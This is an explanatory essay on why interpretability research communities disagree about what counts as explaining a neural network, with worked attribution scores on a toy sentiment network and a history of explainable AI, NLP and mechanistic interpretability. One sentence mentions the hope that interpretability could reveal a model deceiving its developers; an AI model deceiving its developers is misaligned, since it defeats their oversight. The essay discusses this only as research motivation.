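# Why interpretability communities disagree about what counts as having explained a model

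## What interpretability methods examine, and a small network to try them on

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained machine-learning model produces its outputs. Most of it concerns neural networks, which compute their answers through layers of simple arithmetic and learn their behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. The older name "explainable AI" (XAI) is now used mainly when the explanation is for the people who use a model. Several research communities work on the problem, and in all of them researchers can agree on every measurement of a model and still disagree on whether anyone has explained it.

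More data about a network would not necessarily help explain it. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) pointed out that researchers can inspect every number, operation and intermediate result in a trained network. Yet neither they nor anyone they knew felt they understood how such a network tells a cat from a dog. Researchers have developed more methods since then, but *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still describes an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it.

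A real dispute arose in 2019 over attention, a mechanism in many language models of the time that assigns a weight to each word of the input and combines the information about the words in those proportions. Researchers often displayed the weights as an explanation, assuming that the heavily weighted words were responsible for the output. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested that assumption in *Attention is not Explanation*. In one example, a model scored a film review at 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and its attention mechanism weighted the word "waste" heavily. They kept the rest of the network fixed, searched for a very different set of weights, and found one that weighted "was" heavily instead and gave the same score. Shuffling the weights at random changed the score by a median of only 0.006. They argued that the two words cannot both be the one responsible, so the weights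 do not explain the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, retrained the models and reproduced their accuracy. Using a stricter method of their own, they also confirmed that very different attention weights can lead to nearly the same predictions on some tasks. But they rejected Jain and Wallace's conclusion, partly because Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each review and had never trained a model that would produce the altered weights by itself. They also objected that the claim "depends on one's definition of explanation". Finding a second account of a prediction is a serious problem if an explanation has to be the one true account, but it does not refute an explanation that only has to be one reasonable account.

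According to *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026), much of the argument over whether neural networks are explainable also arises because the two sides expect different types of explanation. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, find no consensus on what constitutes an explanation. They had a language model read 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences of 2023 and 2024. Only 11% of the papers formally defined what their explanations were supposed to achieve, while 56% claimed to test whether the explanations matched the model, so at least 45% claimed such a test without formally defining the goal. The figures are approximate, since the language model agreed with the researchers on 88% of just 25 spot checks, but the gap between 11% and 56% is too wide for that to matter much.

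### The parts of a network

A network receives its input as numbers. For an image, these are the brightness values of the pixels. For text, they stand for tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The numbers pass through a series of layers made up of units, also called neurons. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the outputs are good enough, and they normally stay fixed after that. Activations are the numbers the network computes internally while processing an input, so they vary from input to input.

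The simple function is very often ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. Without a function like this, any stack of layers would amount to a single weighted sum of the inputs, and the effect of one word could never depend on the presence of another.

A gradient measures how sensitive one number in the network is to another. If raising an input by 0.01 raises the output by 0.03, the gradient of the output with respect to that input is about 3. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights, and several interpretability methods use gradients with respect to the inputs instead. A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes around one input, which is a limitation when the input is a word that is either present or absent.

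Current language models are transformers, a type of network built around a more elaborate form of attention. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes self-attention as letting the model weigh the importance of different parts of a sequence while it processes each word. Each layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel. Barez and colleagues explain that, at each position in the text, a head computes a "query" and compares it with a "key" from each position it can draw on. The better the match, the larger the weight. The head then collects information from those positions in proportion to the weights and adds the result to a running total, the residual stream, which later components also read and add to. Heads mainly move information between positions, and ordinary layers of units then transform it.

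Researchers can also intervene on a network by changing something inside it, such as an activation, partway through a computation and observing the output. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero. Patching replaces a component's activation with the value it had on another input. Reading activations can show that information is present, whereas an intervention tests whether the output depends on it. Barez and colleagues reserve "mechanistic" for work that both looks inside the model and supports causal claims with interventions.

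The term "feature" also has more than one meaning. In saliency work, it means a part of the input, such as a pixel or a word. In work on circuits, it means a property that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations, which is a fixed pattern across many units. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that this second usage is itself ambiguous, because researchers say "feature" both for the internal pattern that carries the information and for the thing it stands for, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge.

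### Plausible and faithful explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard statement of a distinction that recurs in most of these debates, between plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, if a developer attaches a text generator to a classifier and trains the generator on explanations written by people, it will probably produce convincing prose, but nothing in its training guarantees that the prose describes what the classifier computed.

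The difference matters most when someone acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because it gives the judge no reason for doubt, whereas an unconvincing one would at least put the judge on guard.

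They conclude that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness. People who already understood the model would not need the explanation, and people who do not understand it can only judge whether the explanation sounds right. Checking whether users make better decisions does not help either. A system could highlight random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with the highlights, even though the highlights would not show what the model relied on. The argument about human ratings applies only to models that nobody understands. When a network is small enough to work through by hand, a person can compare the explanation with the computation.

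Jacovi and Goldberg also warned against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information and will deviate from what the model does on some inputs. They asked for measures of degree, so that researchers could call a method faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs. Their vocabulary is still in use. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, uses both terms and adds utility, which is whether an explanation helps its users achieve their goals. Interpretability communities share the word "faithful", but each has its own tests for it.

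### Four families of method

Attribution methods, also called saliency methods, give each part of the input a score for its contribution to one output. A text of ten words yields ten numbers, which readers usually see as highlighting. Sun lists several ways to get these scores: deleting or masking a word and measuring the change in the output, computing gradients, fitting a simpler model to the network's behaviour near that input, or averaging a word's effect over many combinations of the other words.

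In probing, researchers record a layer's activations for many inputs and train a small classifier, the probe, to predict some property from them, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. If the probe succeeds, the layer holds information about that property.

Concept-based methods explain outputs through properties that people have words for, such as "striped" or "negated". Some look for a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a concept. Others build the network to compute every prediction from a list of named concepts.

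Mechanistic interpretability is both a community and an approach, and it aims to reverse engineer a network's computation from its components. Its best-known work is circuit analysis. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers say carries out one behaviour, and their evidence comes largely from interventions.

These families overlap. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 31% of the papers covered concept-based explanations, 19% mechanistic interpretability and 18% attribution. The concept-based category includes sparse autoencoders, which many circuit researchers regard as their own tool. (A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary.) Attribution was more common in practice. Of 34 researchers and practitioners who described a recent project to the same team, 70.6%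 had used it. The sample is small, but the contrast fits a division that Williams and colleagues draw between explanations for various non-specialist audiences and explanations for theorists. They place mechanistic interpretability in the second group.

### A sentiment network with three hidden units

People who develop methods of analysis routinely try them out where they already know the right answer, a practice that *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) describes as standard. The following toy network makes that possible here. It scores the sentiment of a short text from two inputs. The input p is 1 if the word "good" is present and 0 if it is absent, and n does the same for the word "not". Between the inputs and the output are three hidden units, so called because they belong to neither:

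- h1 = ReLU(p − 2n)
- h2 = ReLU(2p + 2n − 3)
- h3 = n

The output is s = h1 − h2, where a positive value means positive sentiment. The network also computes the unit h3 but never uses it.

With two inputs that are each 0 or 1, only four cases exist:

| Text contains | p | n | h1 | h2 | h3 | Output s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither word | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "good" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
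| "not" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "not good" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

In the last row, the sum inside h1 is 1 − 2 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The sum inside h2 is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The output is therefore 0 − 1 = −1. This score does not follow from the two words taken separately. "Good" by itself scores 1 and "not" by itself scores 0, so a network that added up a fixed contribution from each word would give "not good" a score of 1.

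A network this simple makes every method look better than it is. Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe, where three rules are enough for unbeatable play, with Go, where nobody has written down a comparably short set. They suspected that networks trained on complicated tasks are more like Go. The toy network is clearly more like tic-tac-toe, so a method that succeeds on it may still fail on a language model. The toy network is still useful for comparing methods, because everyone can see all of its weights, all of its activations and its output for every possible input. If two methods give different accounts of it, the difference can't be due to hidden information or the network's size.

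What, then, would count as explaining the −1? The arithmetic above is complete, and for three units some readers will find it sufficient. The same kind of account for a large language model would run to billions of terms and leave its reader no wiser. Each family of method offers something shorter:

- Attribution gives two numbers, one for "good" and one for "not", that say how much each word contributed to the −1.
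- Probing gives a list of the properties that a classifier can read from h1, h2 and h3, such as whether the text contains "not".
- A concept-based method gives a statement about a property with a name, for instance how far the output depends on the text being negated.
- Circuit analysis names the units and connections that produce the −1, with interventions to back up the claim.

All four could be accurate descriptions of the same network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that no single correct explanation of a neural network exists, since the appropriate description depends on its purpose. But once researchers have fixed which questions an explanation must answer, what form it may take, and how to measure its errors, the network determines how well each explanation does, although several may tie for best. For example, someone who asks what would happen to s if h2 stopped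 working can't get the answer from a pair of scores for "good" and "not", however accurate the scores are.

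## How the research communities formed

The four families of methods came from different groups of researchers, who published in different places and had different funders. Explainable AI developed largely around image classifiers and a public demand for explanations of automated decisions. NLP (natural language processing) interpretability developed around computational linguistics conferences. The best-known concept-based methods came from machine-learning researchers, some of whom had come to distrust saliency maps. Mechanistic interpretability began with a small team at OpenAI, and many of its early recruits joined because they were worried about AI safety.

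### Explainable AI and its public

Not long ago, most machine-learning research was about images. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of interpretability research on language models, reports that at ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, more than three times as many papers cited the main computer vision conference as cited any computational linguistics conference. The usual way to explain an image classifier was gradient-based saliency, which produces a heat map of the pixels. Producing the map takes little compute, and anyone can see at a glance whether it highlights a dog or the grass behind it, but looking at the map only tests whether it is plausible.

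Public bodies wanted explanations for people who were not researchers. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a programme called Explainable AI in 2016 and ran it until 2021. The programme aimed to help users understand AI systems, trust them to the right degree and manage them effectively. The teams it funded therefore tested their explanations on people, using measures such as how satisfied users were, how well they could predict what the system would do, and how well they performed a task with its help.

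In Europe, the pressure to explain models came from data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing and entitles the people affected to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in 2016 that it would in effect create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that no such right existed, because the regulation mentions an explanation of a particular decision only in its non-binding preamble.

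The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the argument in February 2025, in a case about a customer rejected by a mobile phone company after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula would not be enough. For this audience, a network's complete arithmetic does not count as an explanation, even though it describes exactly what the network computes.

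Explainable AI still has by far the most publications of these fields. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) searched the Web of Science, a database of academic literature, and found 1,963 publications from 2024 under "explainable artificial intelligence" and 23 under "mechanistic interpretability". Part of the gap arises because, as they point out, the database leaves out blogs and forums, where much mechanistic work appeared, and a phrase search misses papers that do the same work under another name. Moshkovitz and colleagues sorted papers by content and found a far larger share of mechanistic work.

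### Computational linguists and BlackboxNLP

By 2016, NLP researchers were publishing detailed analyses of neural networks. They mostly asked what recurrent networks, then the main language models, had learned about the structure of language. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many of these researchers struggled to find an audience until transformers became dominant in the field and more people wanted to know how such models worked. The first BlackboxNLP workshop met in November 2018 and immediately became one of the most popular workshops at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In 2020 the ACL gave "Interpretability and Analysis" its own track at the main conference.

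The readers of this work knew linguistics and wanted to know whether a network had picked up grammar. Linguists had already spent years labelling text with parts of speech and sentence structure, so a researcher could train a probe on those labels and get an accuracy figure with little effort. But the figure was easy to misread. Some probes seemed to extract more information from random word representations than from trained ones, and critics began to ask what baseline a probe had to beat. Researchers also argued about whether correlation was enough or they had to intervene on the model, and whether they should study single neurons. They had most of these arguments before the mechanistic researchers arrived.

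### The researchers behind concept-based methods

By 2018 several teams had published serious criticisms of saliency maps. Been Kim, then at Google Brain, co-wrote some of the best known. Kim also led the work on TCAV (2018), a method that measures how sensitive a prediction is to a concept that the user defines with examples. The team wanted people without training in machine learning to be able to use it. One test used a model that grades diabetic eye disease, where a specialist could judge whether the model relied on sensible signs. At MIT, David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues had matched single units to labelled visual concepts in 2017. In 2020 a team from Stanford and Google, again including Kim, built named concepts into the network itself.

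These researchers published at general machine-learning and vision conferences, and they never became as separate a community as the NLP or mechanistic researchers did. Reviewers there tend to look for accuracy figures, and the 2020 team showed that its networks predicted about as well as ordinary ones. The intended reader was often an expert in another subject, such as medicine. A medical expert can check a claim about a sign of disease fairly easily with a set of labelled images, but has little use for a pattern that nobody has a name for, even if the network depends on it.

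### Why Olah called the work "mechanistic"

Chris Olah also worked at Google Brain in those years. In posts that Saphra and Wiegreffe quote, Olah recalls a walk with a senior colleague who had been put off by saliency maps and declared that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted a name that would persuade such sceptics to consider a different kind of work. After starting the interpretability team at OpenAI, Olah used "mechanistic interpretability" to describe the team's goal of understanding how a network's weights map to algorithms.

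The name became public through the Circuits thread, a series that OpenAI researchers published in the online journal Distill from March 2020 to April 2021. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues wrote in the opening article, *Zoom In* (2020), that the field had not agreed on how to evaluate its work. Researchers trained in deep learning tended to want a benchmark, while those who studied how people use computers tended to want user studies. Olah and colleagues objected that such standards often measure whether a method is useful rather than whether it yields true statements about the network. They proposed studying a network as a biologist studies an organism and making falsifiable claims about it. For example, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights.

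The team admitted that this rigour has a drawback, since a claim about a circuit covers much less than a claim about the whole model. They also reported spending thousands of hours studying individual neurons, which would be hard to fit around conference deadlines. Once a circuit is written down, though, anyone who has the model can easily test an edit to its weights.

The communities also had different early critics. Neuroscientists were among those who commented on drafts and ideas for the Circuits thread, an experimental format that collected invited articles and commentary. One of them, Brian Wandell, pressed the team in 2019 about tuning curves, a standard way of measuring what a neuron responds to. Olah and colleagues then argued that their evidence for curve-detecting neurons met the standards of neuroscience as they understood them.

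### Four meanings of one word

Researchers now use "mechanistic" for much more than circuits. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings:

- In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic if it finds causal mechanisms inside a network that explain all or part of the way from input to output.
- In the broad technical sense, any research that describes a model's internals is mechanistic.
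- In the narrow cultural sense, the word covers any research by the mechanistic interpretability community.
- In the broad cultural sense, it covers all research on interpreting AI, especially language models.

Anthropic's 2022 report on induction heads fits all four definitions of "mechanistic". Induction heads are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated pattern. Given the text ABABA, they attend to the token that followed an earlier A, and the model predicts B. Deleting words from a prompt and observing how the answer changes is a causal experiment, but it fails both technical definitions because it doesn't examine the model's internals. On the toy sentiment network, a probe that reads "not" from h3 would be mechanistic in both broad senses, and also in the narrow cultural sense if a member of the mechanistic community had trained it. It would fail the narrow technical definition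 because the output doesn't depend on h3.

Some researchers want a stricter definition than any of these, one that requires an explanation to trace a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads alone would no longer qualify. Someone would also have to explain how the model recognises ABABA as a repeating pattern, and how it gets from attending to earlier tokens to predicting B. Most early mechanistic work would fail this test, and Saphra and Wiegreffe note that few people have adopted it.

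The looser meanings may have been hard to avoid. When the circuits researchers who had moved to Anthropic first explicitly defined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2021, they compared their work to reverse engineering a compiled program into readable source code. This definition describes a goal but not what evidence would show that someone had reached it. Reverse engineering a network has to start with inspecting its parts, and people soon called the inspection itself mechanistic.

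The cultural meanings are harder to defend because they classify a paper by who wrote it. Jacob Andreas, an NLP researcher, wrote in 2024 that the distinction seemed to depend mainly on the authors' social network.

### From vision to language

The circuits researchers turned from images to language when Anthropic's Transformer Circuits thread began in December 2021. Their approach had been new in computer vision, but a field with its own workshop and conference track was already studying attention heads, neurons and internal representations in language models. The circuits researchers largely did not engage with that field.

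NLP researchers had been publishing interpretability analyses since 2016, and BlackboxNLP first met more than a year before the Circuits thread opened. These dates don't support Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's account, in which mechanistic interpretability developed first, on blogs and forums, and an NLP interpretability community then formed in response to large language models, mostly unaware of the mechanistic work. Many NLP researchers were indeed unaware of that work at first, because of where it was published.

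Until mid-2023, mechanistic researchers mostly shared their results in chat groups, at invitation-only workshops, and on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where people discuss risks from AI. Many had come from outside NLP, or outside machine learning altogether, because they believed that language models might threaten human survival and that understanding them would reduce the danger. Some in this community opposed publication because they feared it would help others build more powerful models.

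Neel Nanda, who had worked with Olah at Anthropic, took that worry seriously. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Nanda called it the most likely way for the work to do harm, citing as an example a new model architecture that the induction heads paper might have inspired. Nanda worried less about publishing work on small models and specific circuits than about publishing research closely tied to improving the most advanced models.

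Funding came from the same community. In 2021 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, invited proposals for research on the "mechanistic understanding of neural networks". Olah, who had named the research programme, wrote that part of the call, according to the Wikipedia article *Mechanistic interpretability*. His description of what the funder wanted probably gave applicants little reason to add a user study or a linguistic benchmark. The same article reports that 20% of the projects in the summer 2023 cohort of MATS, a training programme for new AI safety researchers, were on mechanistic interpretability. In 2025 Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, said the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

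Forum readers often asked hard questions about a circuit, but unlike conference reviewers, they could not require an author to cite the probing literature or compare a method with the best existing baseline. They cared about whether the work might one day reveal that a model was deceiving its developers. A partial account is risky for that purpose, because the part left out could be the deceptive part. Nanda told AXRP that the aim was to meet an "extremely high standard" by recovering the algorithms a network actually runs, even if one model took a great deal of time and effort.

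### The complaints of 2023 and the reply

Mechanistic interpretability researchers began to publish at academic conferences in 2023, and NLP researchers started to complain in public posts, which Saphra and Wiegreffe collected. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one paper failed to engage with about five years of work on its topic. Michael Saxon complained about people who studied language models without engaging with the ACL literature. Andreas joked about the time of year "when we reinvent probing again", and others wrote that particular results were not new.

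These posts show that the grievance was real and that prominent people shared it, but not how much work was duplicated, since nobody counted. Critics also applied the complaint loosely. Belinkov directed it at a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues about reading and controlling a model through its representations, which is not circuit analysis.

The history of activation patching is better evidence. Nanda's popular 2022 guide to the field credited this method, which became central to circuit analysis, to a 2022 paper known as ROME. ROME used it to find where a language model stores facts and then edited those facts. But two teams had already applied the method to neural networks in 2020. One of them, Atticus Geiger, Kyle Richardson and Christopher Potts, published at BlackboxNLP, a workshop that most mechanistic researchers were not reading.

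Nanda wrote that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" from other interpretability work in its culture, its "research taste" and its ideas about how to establish what is true, but the guide gave no strict technical definition of the field. These criteria work badly for sorting papers. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that the guide classed activation patching as mechanistic but the ROME paper, which used it, as not mechanistic. Taste can still affect what researchers do next, though. Two people may use the same probe, and one may publish its accuracy while the other treats that result as a hint about where to look for the algorithm.

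Mechanistic researchers also produced new results. Saphra and Wiegreffe themselves credit the induction heads work with explaining how pairs of attention heads work together, whereas earlier studies had described heads one at a time. They add that mechanistic researchers more often use causal tests to support explanations based on attention patterns. NLP researchers had also run such tests, but less regularly.

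Nanda made some effort to bridge the gap. In 2023 Nanda described rewriting a study to suit academic interests and language. The study, on how a small network learns arithmetic, appeared at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. BlackboxNLP invited mechanistic researchers to a panel the same year, where Nanda conceded that the new engagement had not reached the specialised NLP venues. One obstacle had been an ACL policy on preprints, which the association has since dropped. In late 2024 Saphra and Wiegreffe found that mechanistic researchers still rarely attended ACL conferences or BlackboxNLP, despite invitations. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review from the mechanistic side, did include a section on how its approach fits into the wider field.

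### Historical accident or different aims?

Saphra and Wiegreffe call the confusion over the word "mechanistic" a historical accident. Olah needed a word to distinguish circuits from saliency maps, and the circuits researchers then moved to language models, where it separated them from people who had never relied much on saliency maps. Nanda's talk of culture and taste suggests instead that the two groups wanted different things. Groups split by accident should have used similar methods from the start and grown closer once they met, while groups with different aims should have kept asking for different evidence even after reading each other's papers.

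The two groups' similar methods suggest that their separation was accidental. Both localised behaviour in neurons and attention heads, trained probes and intervened on activations, and some researchers did so without knowing about the other group's work. Contact also brought the groups closer. Mechanistic researchers adopted gradient-based attribution, which is related to the saliency methods they had meant to distance themselves from by calling their work "mechanistic". In 2025 Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes". That August, Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire invited academic and industry researchers to a joint meeting on the field's next five years. Potts, of the 2020 BlackboxNLP paper, wrote a discussion document for the meeting, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), which treats all these researchers as one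 field facing the same sceptics.

Saphra and Wiegreffe are not neutral observers, however, since both come from NLP interpretability and Wiegreffe co-wrote *Attention is not not Explanation*. They also sort papers into communities by the authors' networks and backgrounds rather than by what the papers try to show, so they were bound to find that the communities differ in culture. Their evidence of shared methods still holds because it doesn't depend on the sorting.

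Differences in aim explain other facts better. A linguist who wants to know whether a model represents grammar has no reason to withhold the answer, but someone who thinks the answer could speed up a dangerous technology does. AI safety describes the mechanistic researchers' goal much better than that of the people who founded BlackboxNLP, though Kowalska and Kwaśnicka write that the two communities shared it. Some of their interests also still differed after 2023, as NLP researchers continued to draw on linguistics and formal language theory while mechanistic researchers were more interested in how abilities emerge during training.

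The two explanations are not independent, because the mechanistic researchers' aims influenced where they published. They used the forums because people discussed existential risk there, and some avoided journals on principle. The split between these two communities therefore probably owes more to where people published than to any deep disagreement about what an explanation is.

Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the work from explainable AI, and the aims of the two fields do conflict. A circuit diagram would not satisfy the customer in the credit case, and Olah's team would not have accepted customer satisfaction as evidence that anyone had found the model's algorithm.

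## Saliency: crediting a prediction to parts of the input

People rejected by an automated credit check usually want to know which facts led to the rejection. A short list of attribution scores might show them that a past bankruptcy counted heavily against them and that their salary hardly mattered. They could then check whether the bankruptcy was recorded by mistake, argue that the company should not use it, or see what to change before they apply again. The strongest argument for attribution is that the scores concern the one decision the person cares about and refer to facts the person already knows. Some attribution methods need only the model's outputs, so an outsider can apply them to a model whose internals are secret.

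Professionals ask similar questions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a doctor using a model that predicts disease from an X-ray, who would want to know whether the prediction depends on a watermark. A method that reliably revealed this dependence would be valuable even if nobody knew how the network processed the watermark.

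Saliency scores are useful only if they mean what readers take them to mean. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) argues that explanations are statistics of a complicated function, and that researchers rarely discuss how these statistics relate to the questions people have. A correct statistic can still mislead, as average income can when someone wants to know what most people earn.

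### Five ways to calculate a score

The simplest score is the gradient of the output with respect to each input. One backward pass gives the gradients for all the inputs, so the method takes little computation even for large images.

To calculate occlusion scores, researchers remove one part of the input, or cover it with something neutral such as a grey square, and record how much the output changes. For text, a word's score is the output with the word minus the output without it.

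LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) creates many variants of the input with different parts missing and runs the model on each. It then fits a weighted sum of the parts to the outputs, giving more influence to the variants closest to the original. Each part's score is its fitted coefficient.

Shapley values come from a 1953 solution to a problem in game theory, namely how to divide a team's winnings among its members. Each part of the input is a player. Its score is the difference it makes when it joins the parts already present, averaged over every order in which the parts could arrive. If there are d parts, and v(S) is the output when only the parts in the set S are present, the score of part i is

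φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i. The number of sets doubles with each additional part, so for long inputs people use approximations, most often one called KernelSHAP, or simply SHAP.

Integrated gradients requires a baseline, which is a reference input such as a black image or an empty text. Researchers move in a straight line from the baseline b to the actual input x and average the gradient along the way:

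IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

Here f is the network's output and α is the fraction of the way along the line to x. Averaging the gradients helps when the output has levelled off near x, because the gradient at x is then close to zero even for an input that made a large difference earlier on the line.

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework in which all five of these methods, and three others, approximate the model around one input with a simpler function. The methods differ in which variants of the input they include and in how they measure the approximation's error.

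### Four sets of scores for "not good"

The toy sentiment network gives "not good" a score of −1. Four of the methods credit that output to the two words as follows:

| Method | "good" | "not" | What the scores measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −2 | −2 | Effect of a tiny change in the input, per unit of change |
| Integrated gradients, from the empty text | −0.5 | −0.5 | Share of the output's change as both inputs rise together from 0 to 1 |
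| Occlusion | −1 | −2 | Effect of the word when the other word is present |
| Shapley values | 0 | −1 | Effect of adding the word, averaged over both orders |

At "not good", small changes to the inputs leave h1 at 0, while h2 rises by 2 for each unit increase in either input. Since s = h1 − h2, the gradient of s with respect to each input is −2.

For integrated gradients, both inputs equal α on the line from the empty text. The sum inside h1 is α − 2α, which is never positive, and the sum inside h2 is 4α − 3, which is positive only when α exceeds 0.75. The gradient is therefore 0 for the first three quarters of the line and −2 for the last quarter, so it averages −0.5.

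The other two need only the four outputs in the network's table. Deleting "good" leaves "not", which scores 0, so the occlusion score of "good" is −1 − 0 = −1. Deleting "not" leaves "good", which scores 1, so the occlusion score of "not" is −1 − 1 = −2. For the Shapley values, adding "good" first raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding it after "not" lowers the output from 0 to −1, so its average contribution is 0. Adding "not" first leaves the output at 0, and adding it after "good" lowers the output from 1 to −1, so its average contribution is −1.

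These calculations are all correct, but a reader could conclude from them that the two words mattered equally, that "not" mattered twice as much, or that "good" did not matter at all. Someone who plans to delete a word would do better to use the occlusion scores than the gradient. From the gradient, they would expect deleting "good" to raise the output by 2, when it actually raises it by 1. Integrated gradients gives the two words equal scores because the line from the empty text never passes through "good" on its own, the only case where the network's output is positive.

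The scores also depend on each method's settings, so a user who keeps the defaults unknowingly chooses which question the scores answer. If integrated gradients starts from the text "good" instead of the empty text, the scores become 0 and −2, because they now add up to the change in output from 1 to −1. LIME gives 0 and −1, the same as the Shapley values, if its fit weights all four possible texts equally. Giving more weight to the texts closest to "not good" moves LIME's scores towards the occlusion scores, −1 and −2.

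Whatever settings are chosen, a single score per word cannot show that "good" makes a text more positive by itself but more negative after "not". Some methods therefore score pairs of inputs, but this quickly makes the explanation longer.

### Do the axioms pick out the right method?

Supporters of Shapley values and integrated gradients have an answer to this variety. They list properties, or axioms, that any reasonable attribution should have, and show that their method has them. The most common are these:

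- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the output for this input and the output for the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model just adds up a separate function of each input, the score of an input depends only on its own function.
- Null player: an input that never affects the output gets a score of zero.
- Symmetry: inputs that play interchangeable roles get equal scores.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores.

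On "not good", the Shapley values and the integrated gradients each add up to −1, as completeness requires, while the occlusion scores add up to −3 and the gradients to −4. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Transparent AI*, a survey of explanation methods for language models, that LIME can also fail to match the total. With equal weights, LIME's fitted sum predicts −0.5 for "not good" instead of −1.

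Completeness appeals to anyone who thinks of a score as a share of the credit. The Shapley value is also the only rule based solely on the outputs with each part present or absent that satisfies completeness, null player, symmetry and a version of linearity. Integrated gradients can satisfy similar axioms and still give different scores because it also uses inputs between present and absent, such as p = 0.8. It is hard to say what those inputs mean when the part is a word.

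Implementation invariance shows how much the aim of this work differs from that of circuit analysis. If an engineer rewrote the toy network with different hidden units without changing any of its outputs, a circuit researcher would want a new explanation because the algorithm would have changed, but a rejected applicant would have no reason to want one.

Bilodeau and colleagues showed that completeness and linearity can make a method worse at answering the questions people use it for. For example, suppose a second network outputs −n, so it ignores "good". Its Shapley values for "not good" are the same as the toy network's, 0 for "good" and −1 for "not". But deleting "good" changes the toy network's output from −1 to 0 and leaves the second network's output at −1. Someone who sees only the scores can't tell which network produced them, and so can't tell whether the output depends on "good".

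Their main theorem extends this to any complete and linear method and to any class of models about as flexible as ordinary neural networks. Suppose a user wants to decide between two hypotheses about how the output responds to one input near a given example, for instance that raising an applicant's income raises or lowers the chance of a loan. Specificity is the user's worst-case chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the worst-case chance of rejecting it when the second is true. The theorem states that

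specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which a user could match by ignoring the scores and tossing a coin. The proof relies on the baseline. Completeness ties the scores to the network's behaviour far from the example, so it is always possible to construct a network that behaves in any chosen way near the example and has any chosen score.

This worst case might never arise in practice, since training does not pick networks at random from everything the architecture allows. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets and checked the scores against the networks' behaviour. For 20 test examples per network, they moved one input at a time up and down by as much as a tenth of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing at predicting whether raising or lowering the input would increase the output, or whether the output was sensitive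 to the input at all. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (an average of gradients over noisy copies of the input) could do better on simple tables of data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

These results rule out some common readings of Shapley values, though they don't make the values wrong as a division of credit. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that treated Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's outcome, the same mistake as concluding that "good" has no effect in the toy network. They advise defining the question first and then running the model many times on suitably changed inputs. For example, to find out whether a higher income would help the rejected applicant, someone should run the model with a higher income entered.

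### Randomising the network

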